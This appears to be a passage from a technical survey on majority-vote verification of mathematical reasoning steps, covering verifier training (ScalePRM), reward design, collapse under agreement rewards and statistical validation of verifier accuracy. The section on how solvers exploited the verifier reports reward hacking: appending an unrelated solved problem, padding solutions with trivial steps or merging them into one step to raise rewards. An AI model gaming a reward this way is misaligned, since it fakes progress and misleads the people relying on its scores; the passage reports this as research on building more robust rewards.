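When the verifiers agree and no contradiction appears, more votes of the same kind add little. For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates how likely a panel's members are to miss the same errors, and checks the riskiest claims the panel accepted against source documents. For mathematical steps, *Reasoning Consensus* suggests running the arithmetic or code in the steps with the most support. This can catch a wrong sum that every model has accepted, because a calculator is not subject to the errors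 the models share.

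## Using majority verdicts to train verifiers and to reward solvers

A model that learns to judge steps needs reliably labelled examples, which are expensive. PRM800K, the most widely used collection, has 800,000 human step labels but covers only 12,000 problems. Automatic methods avoid human labelling but need a known answer, which proofs and unsolved problems lack. For instance, some test whether continuations from a step reach the known answer.

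Labeling solutions by the majority of sampled verdicts requires no annotators or reference answers. The repeated sampling is needed only to create the training labels, because a new verifier trained on them can judge a solution in a single call.

### Building the training set

Rahman and colleagues tested this idea with ScalePRM, which they first circulated in December 2025 under the name SPARK. The main scores are the same in both versions. The pipeline runs as follows:

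1. Draw 8,000 mathematics problems at random from an existing collection.
2. Have Qwen2.5-14B write eight solutions to each, which gives 64,000 solutions.
3. Have a larger model, Qwen3-32B, check each solution 16 times without seeing the answer. Each check explains and labels every step.
4. Take the majority of the 16 labels on each step.
5. Pick at random one of the 16 checks whose labels match the majority on every step, and keep its full text as the training example.
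6. Fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B on the examples.

The fifth operation selects one check because majority labels come without an explanation, and one pieced together from several checks might contradict itself. A verifier that outputs only labels could learn from the majority labels directly. But the selection discards the vote margins, so a step that passed by 9 to 7 gets the same label as one that passed by 16 to 0. The vote also doesn't cover the explanations, so the chosen check may have the right labels for the wrong reasons.

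Sometimes none of the 16 checks matches the majority on every step. Suppose each label agrees with the majority 90% of the time, independently of the others. Then 0.1% of 10-step solutions have no matching check, compared with 13% of 20-step solutions. At 80% agreement, the figures are 16% and 83%. Dropping such a solution loses the labels on all its steps, including any on which the 16 checks were unanimous. Long and disputed solutions are also dropped more often, and these may be the most useful ones to learn from.

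Rahman and colleagues do not describe a fallback for unmatched solutions. They report about 63,000 examples "after filtering" for every labelling method, including single verification, which needs no match. If they simply dropped unmatched solutions, there could have been only about 1,000 of them. Such a small number is plausible because one call labels all the steps, so the dissenting labels may come from a few checks while the rest agree fully.

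### How well the trained verifiers did

The pipeline produced two kinds of verifier, one that outputs only labels and one that writes an explanation before each label. The table shows their balanced F1 on ProcessBench for each method of making the training data. In the critique method, the verifier writes a critique of its own check and merges the two.

| Source of the training labels | Labels only | Labels with explanations |
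|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, then a critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Outcome-level vote | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Outcome-level vote, then a critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Step-level vote | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Verifier shown the correct answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Step-level voting did best in both columns. With 3,400 test solutions, chance can move each average by roughly a point, so the gain of 3.6 points over single checks is unlikely to be due to chance, but the leads of 0.9 over outcome-level voting and 1.1 over the verifier shown the answer could be. On OlympiadBench, the label-only verifier did better with outcome-level votes (66.6) than with step-level votes (64.5).

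Qwen3-32B is stronger than the model it helped to train, so part of each score may reflect the teacher's strength. Rahman and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B as the teacher. Single checks then gave 61.8 and step-level votes gave 65.1, so voting helped even when the teacher was no stronger than the student.

These scores measure the votes only indirectly, through the models trained on them. To check the votes directly, Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions without seeing the synthetic labels. The step-level majority agreed with their labels on 89% of steps and a single check agreed on 76%, so voting cut disagreements by more than half. Many of the single checks' errors on these steps must therefore have been chance mistakes. But if most of the 788 steps were sound, overall agreement could have risen even if voting caught a smaller share of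 the faulty ones.

The 13-point gap between the labels shrank to 3.6 points between the trained verifiers. The two measures use different scales, but training may also have reduced the effect of random label errors, as voting does. A model that sees many similar steps tends to learn the usual label for that kind of step, so random errors partly cancel. Errors shared by all the samples do not cancel, so the new verifier learns them too.

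### How a known answer can mislead a verifier

A verifier that was given the correct answer produced slightly worse training data than a vote taken without it. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which knowing whether the final answer is correct biases the verifier's judgment of the steps. The verifier then accepts flawed steps in solutions with correct answers and rejects sound steps in solutions with wrong ones. It could easily make this kind of mistake on the die trace.

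Seeing the answer raised the score of a single check from 63.9 to 66.4, so the scores do not show that the answer did more harm than good. Sixteen votes without the answer helped slightly more. The natural next experiment would take a step-level majority over 16 checks that all include the answer, although voting would not remove anchoring if it is a fixed tendency.

### Rewarding a solver with the trained verifier

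Rahman and colleagues also used their verifiers in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. The solver, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 16 solutions to each problem. Each solution received a reward of 1 if the verifier's final verdict was "yes" and the format was valid, and 0 otherwise. Training made solutions with above-average rewards more likely. In this basic version, the step labels affect the reward only indirectly: the verifier writes them before its final verdict, so they can influence it.

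| Reward | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.5% |
| Final answer matches the known answer | 43.9% |
| Verifier with labels only | 44.1% |
| Verifier with explanations | 47.4% |

The verifier with explanations beat the reward based on known answers. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and it led by a single problem on both. However, averaging 16 attempts per problem gives a similar gap, 45.2% against 41.4%, so the lead doesn't depend on one set of answers. The verifier may have done better because it withholds the reward from lucky guesses, though the experiment did not isolate this effect.

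The label-only model was the best verifier on ProcessBench, scoring 67.5, but using it as a reward barely improved on using known answers. The model with explanations scored 65.7 but was a better source of rewards, producing the 47.4% result. A benchmark of finished solutions does not test how well a verifier works when a solver is being trained to maximize its scores.

### How solvers exploited the verifier

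The solver found three ways to raise its reward without doing better mathematics.

**Appending a solved problem.** Without format rules, the solver attempted the given problem and then added an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case it gave a wrong answer to a question about walking speed, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and the verifier gave the whole response full marks. With both step-labelling verifiers, rewards reached the maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues closed this loophole by allowing only one answer per response and nothing after it.

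**Adding trivial steps.** One version of the reward included the share of steps marked correct:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps/all steps) + 0.6 × final verdict,

where the verdict counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The solver responded by splitting simple operations into many steps. A problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later on. If a rejected solution has three flawed steps, stretching it from 19 steps to 39 raises its reward from 0.34 to 0.37, though the flaws are still there.

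Another version divided the reward for each step by the number of steps. The solver then put its entire solution into a single step, which earned the full reward.

A better majority vote would not have prevented these exploits. The votes covered ordinary solutions from Qwen2.5-14B, so the verifier's training data had no examples of a response that answers a different question. Step rewards can still be useful with safeguards. The most successful version reinforced only the steps marked correct in accepted solutions and discouraged only those marked incorrect in rejected ones. It reached 44.0% on three of the benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the basic reward. It needed a penalty on the number of steps, because without one the solver padded its solutions with this version too.

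### Rewarding agreement directly

A simpler scheme uses no separate verifier. The solver answers a problem many times and is rewarded for each solution whose final answer matches the most common one. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called this test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test problems without seeing the correct answers. They took the majority over 64 solutions per problem and trained on 32 of them.

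After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on 500 MATH problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA's science questions. Training could also make a model's single answers more accurate than its majority answers had been before training. On AMC, another competition set, the difference was more than 20 points on average for a smaller model. As the solver improves, so do its majority answers and the labels taken from them.

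On AIME 2024, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the problems at the start, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits", in which a wrong answer correctly earns nothing because it differs from the majority answer, even though the majority answer is also wrong. Before training, the most common answer accounted for only 16.6% of the model's answers on average, so most wrong answers differed from it.

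That 92% overstates the quality of the training signal. Suppose 11 of 64 solutions give the same wrong answer, four give the right one, and the other 49 are spread across other wrong answers. Those 49 correctly receive no reward, so 77% of the rewards are correct. But all 11 rewarded solutions are wrong, and training on this problem makes their answer more common. The gains must come from problems where the majority is right, or from habits that carry over from one problem to another.

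### Why rewarding agreement leads to collapse

In the SPARK version of their paper, Rahman and colleagues also tried this kind of reward, but with votes on final answers rather than verdicts about steps. They treated the consensus of 16 solutions as the correct answer. Accuracy at first kept pace with training on known answers, then collapsed after 150 training steps because the solver had learned to earn the maximum reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

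He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive this outcome from the reward. Let p be the probability that the solver gives the current majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty that keeps the solver close to its previous version. If each round of training ran to its optimum, the new probability would be

p′ = p × e^(1/β)/(p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

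Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 30% rises to 54%, then 76%, then 90%. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction. The formula is the same whether or not the answer is right. SPARK scores each solution against the average of its group, so once a solver has settled on one answer, training also can't move it to another, because all 16 solutions earn the same reward and none is above average.

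A fixed verifier breaks this loop. Its weights never change, so repeating a wrong answer does not make the verifier more likely to accept it. The solver can still find the verifier's existing weaknesses, as the appended problems show, but it cannot create new ones.

He and colleagues found the predicted rise and fall in experiments with a small Qwen model and about 17,000 problems. Training on majority answers at first matched or beat training on known answers on three competition benchmarks, but later accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. This happened with nearly every choice of settings, and the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also trained the model on individual problems, using a related reward for confidence. Its greedy answer switched between right and wrong on only three of 25 problems. On the other 22, the model became surer of the answer it already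 preferred.

The success of Zuo and colleagues is compatible with these failures. They trained on small benchmarks, such as the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and He and colleagues find that small datasets prevent collapse because training on them changes the model only locally. He and colleagues also trained a model on single problems where the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong, and its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Early gains are therefore a poor guide to whether the labels are correct, because a model can improve for a while even when trained on wrong ones.

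### Which models can learn from their own majority

The solver's starting ability also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 1,024 problems with majority answers as the reward. Only models with extra mathematical pretraining improved. A general Qwen model gained for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

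Llama models failed in this study, although Zuo and colleagues had raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH problems from 48.6% to 63.7%. The results may differ because Zuo and colleagues measured accuracy on the same problems they trained on, while Rahman, Shen and colleagues used separate benchmarks. A model can become more consistent on a fixed set of problems without getting better at new ones.

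Rahman, Shen and colleagues attribute the failures to the reasoning steps. They had a language model judge whether each solution's reasoning supported its answer, and found that on mathematics the Llama model often reached correct answers through steps that did not justify them. Its answers were also more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety does not explain the failure. A Llama model improved with majority rewards when it was fine-tuned on worked reasoning before the reinforcement learning, but not when it was fine-tuned on final solutions alone. Agreement on answers seems to be a more useful reward when the model's steps already justify its answers.

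### Can the vote share prevent collapse?

Several methods try to make agreement rewards safer by treating strong and weak majorities differently. *DiSCTT* (Moradi and Mudur, 2026) uses supervised training on problems where most samples agree and reinforcement learning on the rest, re-sorting the problems as the model changes. It was more accurate than test-time reinforcement learning on six benchmarks. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when it meets a strict standard of agreement, and labels some answers as wrong to narrow the search.

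These methods guard against majorities that might change if the model answered again, but not against wrong answers that the model reliably prefers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the model's outputs alone generally cannot reveal such an error, and that more samples cannot correct it. Their method therefore only limits the harm from chance variation in the vote, by training more cautiously on problems with low vote shares. It matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons. If the model's samples agreed strongly on a wrong answer, DiSCTT would treat the problem as easy and use it directly for supervised training.

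Correcting such a mistake requires information from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check answers, which can overturn a wrong majority answer. He and colleagues likewise favour rewards from programs, proof checkers and other procedures that stay equally strict as the solver changes. Their early experiments with such rewards showed steady improvement without the collapse.

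### Rewarding agreement on verdicts

These experiments all reward agreement on final answers. A developer could also train a verifier by rewarding it for matching its own majority verdict on each step, but this would probably be more dangerous. Lucky hits depend on wrong answers differing from each other, and a verdict has only one wrong value. If the majority verdict on a step is wrong, the incorrect samples are rewarded and the correct ones are not, so all the rewards on that step are wrong, compared with 23% in the example with 64 answers.

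If the verifier catches a flaw only 35% of the time, the majority will usually accept the flawed step, so training will reward acceptance. Under He and colleagues' formula with β = 1, three full rounds would cut the catch rate to 17%, then 7%, then 3%. The verifier's verdicts would become more consistent because it would miss the flaw more often.

ScalePRM avoids this spiral because the model that produces the votes never trains on them. The new verifier learns the errors that the votes share, but this happens only once. The spiral would return if a developer used the new verifier to label the next training set and repeated this over several generations.

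## Testing on labelled steps whether agreement can be trusted

A vote count cannot reveal an error that every sample repeats. Anyone who plans to rely on votes should therefore first try them on steps whose status they already know. The procedure is:

1. Collect traces from the solver that will be in use, on the same kind of problem, and have experts label every step as sound or flawed.
2. Sample about 20 verdicts on each step, with the same verifier, prompt and temperature as in real use.
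3. Calculate the pass rate and catch rate of a single verdict.
4. Calculate a catch rate for each flawed step separately, and count the flaws that the verifier usually accepts.
5. Plot how often the majority is right against the vote share, with separate curves for accepted and rejected steps.
6. Calculate intervals for these figures by resampling whole problems.

### The same problems and the same solver

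Unanimity can be poor evidence of correctness on hard problems. The system in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* accepts unanimous answers without checking them. This happened in 74.1% of cases on GSM8K but only 10.1% on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and 46.2% of the unchecked JEEBench answers were wrong. These votes concerned final answers rather than steps, but the result suggests that agreement shown to be reliable on easier problems should not be assumed reliable on harder ones.

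A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the proof. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 experts grade more than 5,000 proofs by language models, then tested models as judges of whole proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged proofs by OpenAI's o3 with 91.6% accuracy but its own with only 79.4%. Three of the four models in this comparison judged their own proofs least accurately. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that an attempt to use smaller models as verifiers failed because the models were either too inaccurate or biased in favour of certain solvers.

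### Catch rates, flaw by flaw

With n flawed steps and one verdict on each, a measured catch rate c has a 95% interval of roughly

c ± 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n).

If the catch rate is near one half, measuring it on 100 flawed steps gives an interval of about ten percentage points either side, and using 400 narrows that to about five. If one step in five is flawed, finding 100 flawed steps means labelling about 500 steps. The Hard2Verify annotators spent more than 500 hours on 1,860 steps, so at their pace, labelling 500 would take over 130 hours of expert work.

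Extra verdicts cost far less than extra labels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into differences between items and chance variation within each item. Repeated sampling reduces only the second part. If q is the chance that one verdict catches a particular flaw, and the verifier gives K verdicts on each of n flaws, then

variance of the average catch rate = (variance of q + average of q(1 − q)/K)/n.

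In the earlier example, 70% of flaws have an 80% chance of detection and the rest have a 10% chance. Twenty verdicts on each of 100 flaws measure the average chance of detection about as precisely as single verdicts on 220 flaws. More than 20 verdicts per flaw would add little precision.

Repeated verdicts also show how catch rates differ between flaws. The average catch rate in the example is 59%, but no single flaw has a rate near that. Out of 20 verdicts, an easy flaw gets 16 rejections on average and a hard one gets two, so a chart of the counts has two separate humps. Flaws with catch rates near 50% are harder to classify, because one with a 40% catch rate will still get more than ten rejections in 13% of cases.

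The share of flawed steps that the verifier accepts more than half the time matters most, because more votes will not catch them. In the earlier calculation, this share had to be at most 4% to keep flaws to 1% of accepted steps. Showing with 95% confidence that the share is that low takes about 75 flawed steps, with the verifier accepting none of them more than half the time.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise in an evaluation. For a verifier, a temperature of zero would hide the difference between a flaw it catches 60% of the time and one it always catches.

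### Separate curves for accepted and rejected steps

A single curve of accuracy against vote share can mislead badly because it pools acceptances with rejections. Suppose the lenient verifier described earlier, with a pass rate of 0.9 and a catch rate of 0.4, gives nine independent votes on each step, and 20% of the steps are flawed. When the vote is 5–4 for rejection, the majority is right 98% of the time. When it is 5–4 for acceptance, the majority is right 11% of the time. Both have a vote share of 5/9, so the pooled curve would show an accuracy of 44% for either result.

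Close votes are uncommon, so some points on the curves will be based on few steps. In a sample of 600 steps, this verifier would accept only about 34 by a 5–4 vote. A user who chooses an acceptance threshold from the curves should measure its performance on a different set of problems, because a threshold fitted to chance variation will look better than it is.

Difficulty can also make the vote share look more informative than it is. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) study ways of weighting votes on final answers. They note that pooling samples across problems mixes how well a score separates right from wrong answers within a problem with its tendency to be lower on hard problems. The same could happen with steps. If votes are more divided and flaws more common on hard problems, the vote share will predict correctness overall even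 if it can't identify which step of a particular trace is flawed. The pooled curve is still useful for deciding which steps to trust, but locating an error requires comparing steps within each trace.

### How many unanimous steps to check

Suppose a user intends to trust any step that all the verdicts accept, and experts find no flaw in n such steps. If the true flaw rate is p and the steps are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the flaw rate. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 steps. Each flaw that turns up raises the number:

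| Flaws found among accepted steps | Steps needed to show a rate below 5% | Steps needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

The verifier has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If 0.5% of unanimously accepted steps are flawed, a sample of 299 has only a 22% chance of containing no flawed steps. At 0.1%, the chance rises to 74%.

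A small sample can miss the flaws that remain after a unanimous vote. In the example with easy and hard flaws, 4.4% of the steps that passed all nine votes were flawed. A user who checked 50 such steps would find no flaws about one time in ten, while one who checked 300 would find about 13. Since only 53% of all steps pass unanimously, the user would need to collect about 570 steps to get those 300.

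These calculations assume that steps are independent, but steps from one problem come from the same solver, use the same method and are often affected by the same mistake. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Hard2Verify has 1,860 steps, about 23 per problem. If the correlation between results on steps of the same problem were 0.1, they would carry as much information as about 580 independent steps.

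To allow for this, the user can draw problems at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeping each problem's traces, steps and verdicts together. The user then recalculates the rate on several thousand such samples and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Comparisons between two voting rules should use the same resampled problems for both, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for clustered and paired comparisons.

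Resampling fails when the sample contains no flaws, because every resample also has none and the interval shrinks to zero. It's then safest to take one step per problem. With 300 flawless steps from 30 problems, the upper bound on the flaw rate would be 1% if the steps were independent, but 10% if each problem's steps were either all sound or all flawed.

### Stress tests

An ordinary sample may contain few of the steps that mislead a particular verifier, so the user should add some. Valid but unusual steps test the pass rate. One model for these is Mazdarani and Toxtli's set of altered equations, most of which verifiers wrongly rejected. *SLMJury* (2026) also reports that judges sometimes rejected correct competition solutions that used uncommon notation or non-standard derivations.

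Researchers can measure how often judges catch errors, without expert labelling, by planting the errors themselves. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) started from 720 solutions with correct answers and made several edited copies of each. One edit replaced a number in the middle of the solution with a similar one. Another replaced only the final answer, and a third replaced the correct answer with the same wrong value everywhere it appeared. Each judge gave three verdicts on each solution as a whole. For two judges, DeepSeek's V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, the table shows the percentage of solutions that a majority of verdicts accepted and the percentage that all three accepted.

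| Edit | V4-Flash: majority | V4-Flash: all three | Qwen3.6: majority | Qwen3.6: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 | 89.2 | 97.8 | 81.2 |
| One number in the middle | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.2 | 81.0 |
| Final answer only | 18.1 | 6.4 | 34.3 | 7.8 |
| Final answer everywhere | 24.6 | 12.4 | 54.2 | 27.8 |

Changing a number in the middle of a solution made no detectable difference, even under the any-objection rule. Both judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer when the rest of the solution agreed with it, which suggests that they were mainly comparing the working with the answer. Qwen3.6's lower figures under the rule requiring three acceptances are partly due to the 8.5% of its replies that contained no verdict, which the rule counted as rejections.

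One weakness of the test is that Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether later steps used the altered number. Most of the solutions ran to thousands of tokens, and some of the edits may have been harmless slips in an aside. A better test would alter only values that a person has confirmed the argument depends on.

A third kind of test uses flawed traces with correct answers, because a verifier can solve the problem itself and approve any trace that reaches the same answer. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built such traces by shuffling the steps of sound solutions, deleting an essential step, removing a premise from the question, or substituting a circular argument. GPT-5 recognised 51.6% of these traces as flawed, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, recognised 83.4%. This weakness would not have shown up on the two control sets alone, where all nine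 models accepted at least 90.5% of sound solutions and rejected at least 97.4% of flawed ones with wrong answers.

In one case GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a circular argument, crediting the student with an equation they had not written. Whether some of the other flaws count as errors depends more on the marking standard. People recruited for the study did little better than chance at noticing a deleted step, perhaps because many readers would fill in the gap without objecting.

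Problems that ask for a proof of a false statement provide a similar test. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes one in algebra. Human graders gave the supposed proofs zero, while nearly all the leading models used as judges gave them at least 0.9 out of 1.

In all these tests, a rejection should count as catching an error only if the verifier gives the right reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice citations of technical documents that newer versions have replaced. In a pilot where the judge saw only the citation, a Gemini model objected to all 24 faulty citations but gave the right reason for only 11.

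### Precision against coverage

Precision is the share of accepted results that are correct, and coverage is the share of all cases in which the method accepts a result. A user can usually raise a method's precision by accepting fewer results, so comparing the precision of two methods is fair only when their coverage is similar.

Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, compared step checking with answer voting on this basis. In their system, one model rewrites a solution as a chain of small steps, each with a stated justification, and other models judge the steps, though not by vote. The system may repair a step that fails, and then either certifies the answer or declines to. On 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, attempted three times each, it certified 105 of 300 answers, and 92 of those were correct. Precision was 87.6%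 at 35% coverage, compared with 56.3% accuracy for the solver's first answers.

The system produced about 44,800 output tokens per question and the solver about 5,300 per answer, so eight sampled answers used roughly as many output tokens as the system. Gupta and colleagues accepted a question only if all eight answers chose the same option. This also gave 35% coverage, and 29 of the 35 accepted answers (82.9%) were correct.

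The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, calculated by resampling questions, so the data do not show which method is more precise. If the difference stayed at 4.8 points, an interval calculated this way would need nearly 800 questions to exclude zero.

The coverage of voting depended on whether samples with no readable answer, 107 of the 800, counted as dissent. The 35% figure counts them as dissent, so a single unreadable sample disqualifies a question. If only readable answers count, they agree on 57% of questions, with a precision of 82.5%. Ignoring the unreadable samples added 22 questions, 18 of them with correct answers, and hardly changed precision. The stricter count can still matter when very few answers are readable. With 30 samples per question, two of the 41 unanimous questions had only three or four readable answers, so requiring a minimum number of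 readable votes is a sensible compromise.

Comparing the two methods at equal output tokens also favours the checking system, because it reads about 71,600 input tokens per question while a single solver call reads about 800. With 30 samples, voting reached 92.7% precision at 41% coverage but used 1.57 times as many tokens in total as the checking system.

Coverage can be low for reasons other than doubt among the judges. On problems from AIME 2025, the system certified 19 of 90 attempts and recorded two declines, while the other 69 ended in technical errors. In a separate run on 100 problems, 52 of the 88 completed cases ended because the rewriting model had not produced a valid chain, and no judge saw them. Anyone measuring coverage should record why each unaccepted case ended.

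### Agreement beyond chance

A correct answer doesn't show that the certified steps are sound, so Gupta and colleagues had other models audit all 105 certified chains without the answer key. An auditor from the GPT family accepted 67.6% of the chains and rejected 25 whose answers were correct. No human checked these verdicts. Smaller open-weight auditors accepted about 89–94% of the chains, but Cohen's kappa was 0.04 for one pair of them and −0.005 for another, which means each pair agreed about as often as expected by chance.

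Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

If the two judges accept shares a₁ and a₂ of the items, the agreement expected by chance is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). Kappa is 0 when agreement is at this level and 1 when it is perfect.

When two auditors accept nearly everything, chance alone produces high agreement. Suppose each rejects ten of 105 chains. If their rejections were unrelated, their expected agreement would be 82.8%. If they reject one chain in common, they agree on 82.9% of the chains, and kappa is 0.01. If they reject five in common, they agree on 90.5%, and kappa is 0.45. Kappa therefore depends almost entirely on how many of these few rejections the auditors share.

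The GPT and Claude auditors agreed on 46 of the 57 chains that both judged, or 80.7%. Their raw agreement was lower than in the example, but their kappa was 0.57, because each rejected about a third of the chains, which put chance agreement at only 55%.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, describe the same effect among three people rating clinical trials, who agreed 84% of the time on one feature but had a kappa of 0.04. They recommend a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.88 for the same ratings. AC1 would not help much here, because two auditors that each accepted a random 90% of chains without reading them would still get an AC1 of about 0.78.

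A kappa near zero therefore means that the open-weight auditors' few rejections coincided about as often as expected by chance. It does not show whether either auditor was right. The number of chains both rejected is more informative than either statistic, but measuring accuracy still requires labels.

### When the labels are wrong

Expert labels contain errors too, and Mahdavi and colleagues criticise the test set from *The Open Proof Corpus* for this. They put the human graders' accuracy at 90.4% and note that a majority vote over eight verdicts from GPT-OSS-120B scored 87.67%, which would leave little room to measure a stronger verifier.

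However, 90.4% is how often two graders agreed with each other. If each grader errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904.

Dekoninck and colleagues calculate from this that p is about 5%, so a single label is right about 95% of the time and a perfect verifier would score about 95%, not 90.4%. If the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the graders', a measured accuracy of 87.67% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 92%. The set therefore leaves verifiers more room to improve than Mahdavi and colleagues suggest. However, the graders' real error rate may be above 5%, because graders who overlook the same subtle flaw will agree with each other.

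Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because a grader had overlooked an error. A verifier that finds an error the grader missed is marked wrong, as in the rejected proofs that Huang and colleagues reviewed. Labels with a 5% error rate are also too unreliable to show that fewer than 1% of unanimously accepted steps are flawed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, makes a similar point about the 3/n bound: finding no harmful events means little unless the search for them was thorough.

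One remedy is to have other experts re-examine every step where the label and the vote disagree. They should also re-examine a random sample of the steps where the two agree. Otherwise the corrections can only raise the verifier's score, and flaws that both the graders and the verifier missed will stay hidden.

Labels can also be predictable from features unrelated to the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a small classifier on numerical summaries of each problem and proof, and it matched 75.3% of the labels on this test set, more than Claude Sonnet 4 did. They also tried a rule that rejects any problem mentioning a triangle and otherwise accepts proofs with a certain dividing line between sections. The rule scored 65.1%, only slightly above the 64% that rejecting every proof would score, so the classifier is much stronger evidence of the problem. Including both correct and flawed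 work from each solver and on each topic helps guard against this.

### Labels from proof checkers

A program can label some steps. People and models can write proofs in a language called Lean. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks these proofs against the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts a proof of a step from its stated premises, the formal version of that step follows from those premises.

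The kernel can't confirm that the formal version means the same as the original sentence, so someone must compare the two, as Gupta and colleagues note about using Lean to audit their certified chains. A failed proof attempt doesn't show that a step is flawed, since the prover may have missed a proof. To label a step as flawed, the user needs a counterexample or a proof that the conclusion does not follow. A successful formal proof may also reach the claim by a different route from the trace, so the original justification could still be wrong.

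Formal checking is especially useful for finding missing premises. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example of a step that derives a conclusion from two facts but omits the rule connecting them. A formal verifier rejected the step, while the language-model judges accepted it, apparently filling in the rule themselves.

Simpler programs check less. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) uses computer algebra to test every equation in a trace, which catches errors such as 48 − 3 = 44. A solution can answer the wrong question even if all its equations are true, so separate checks compare the quantities in the trace with those in the problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses artificial arithmetic problems in which every quantity has a name and a definition, so that a program can check each step. The program ignores which operation combines two quantities, so a trace can pass and still reach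 a wrong answer.

Testing only on steps that a program can check may also make the verifier look better than it is. In *C2-Faith* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini tended to catch planted errors in steps with concrete mathematical content, such as fractions and roots. The errors it missed were more often in procedural steps, with words like "let" and "substitute". A test set of only algebra would contain too few procedural steps. Programs can label the calculations, which leaves experts more time to label the steps in prose.
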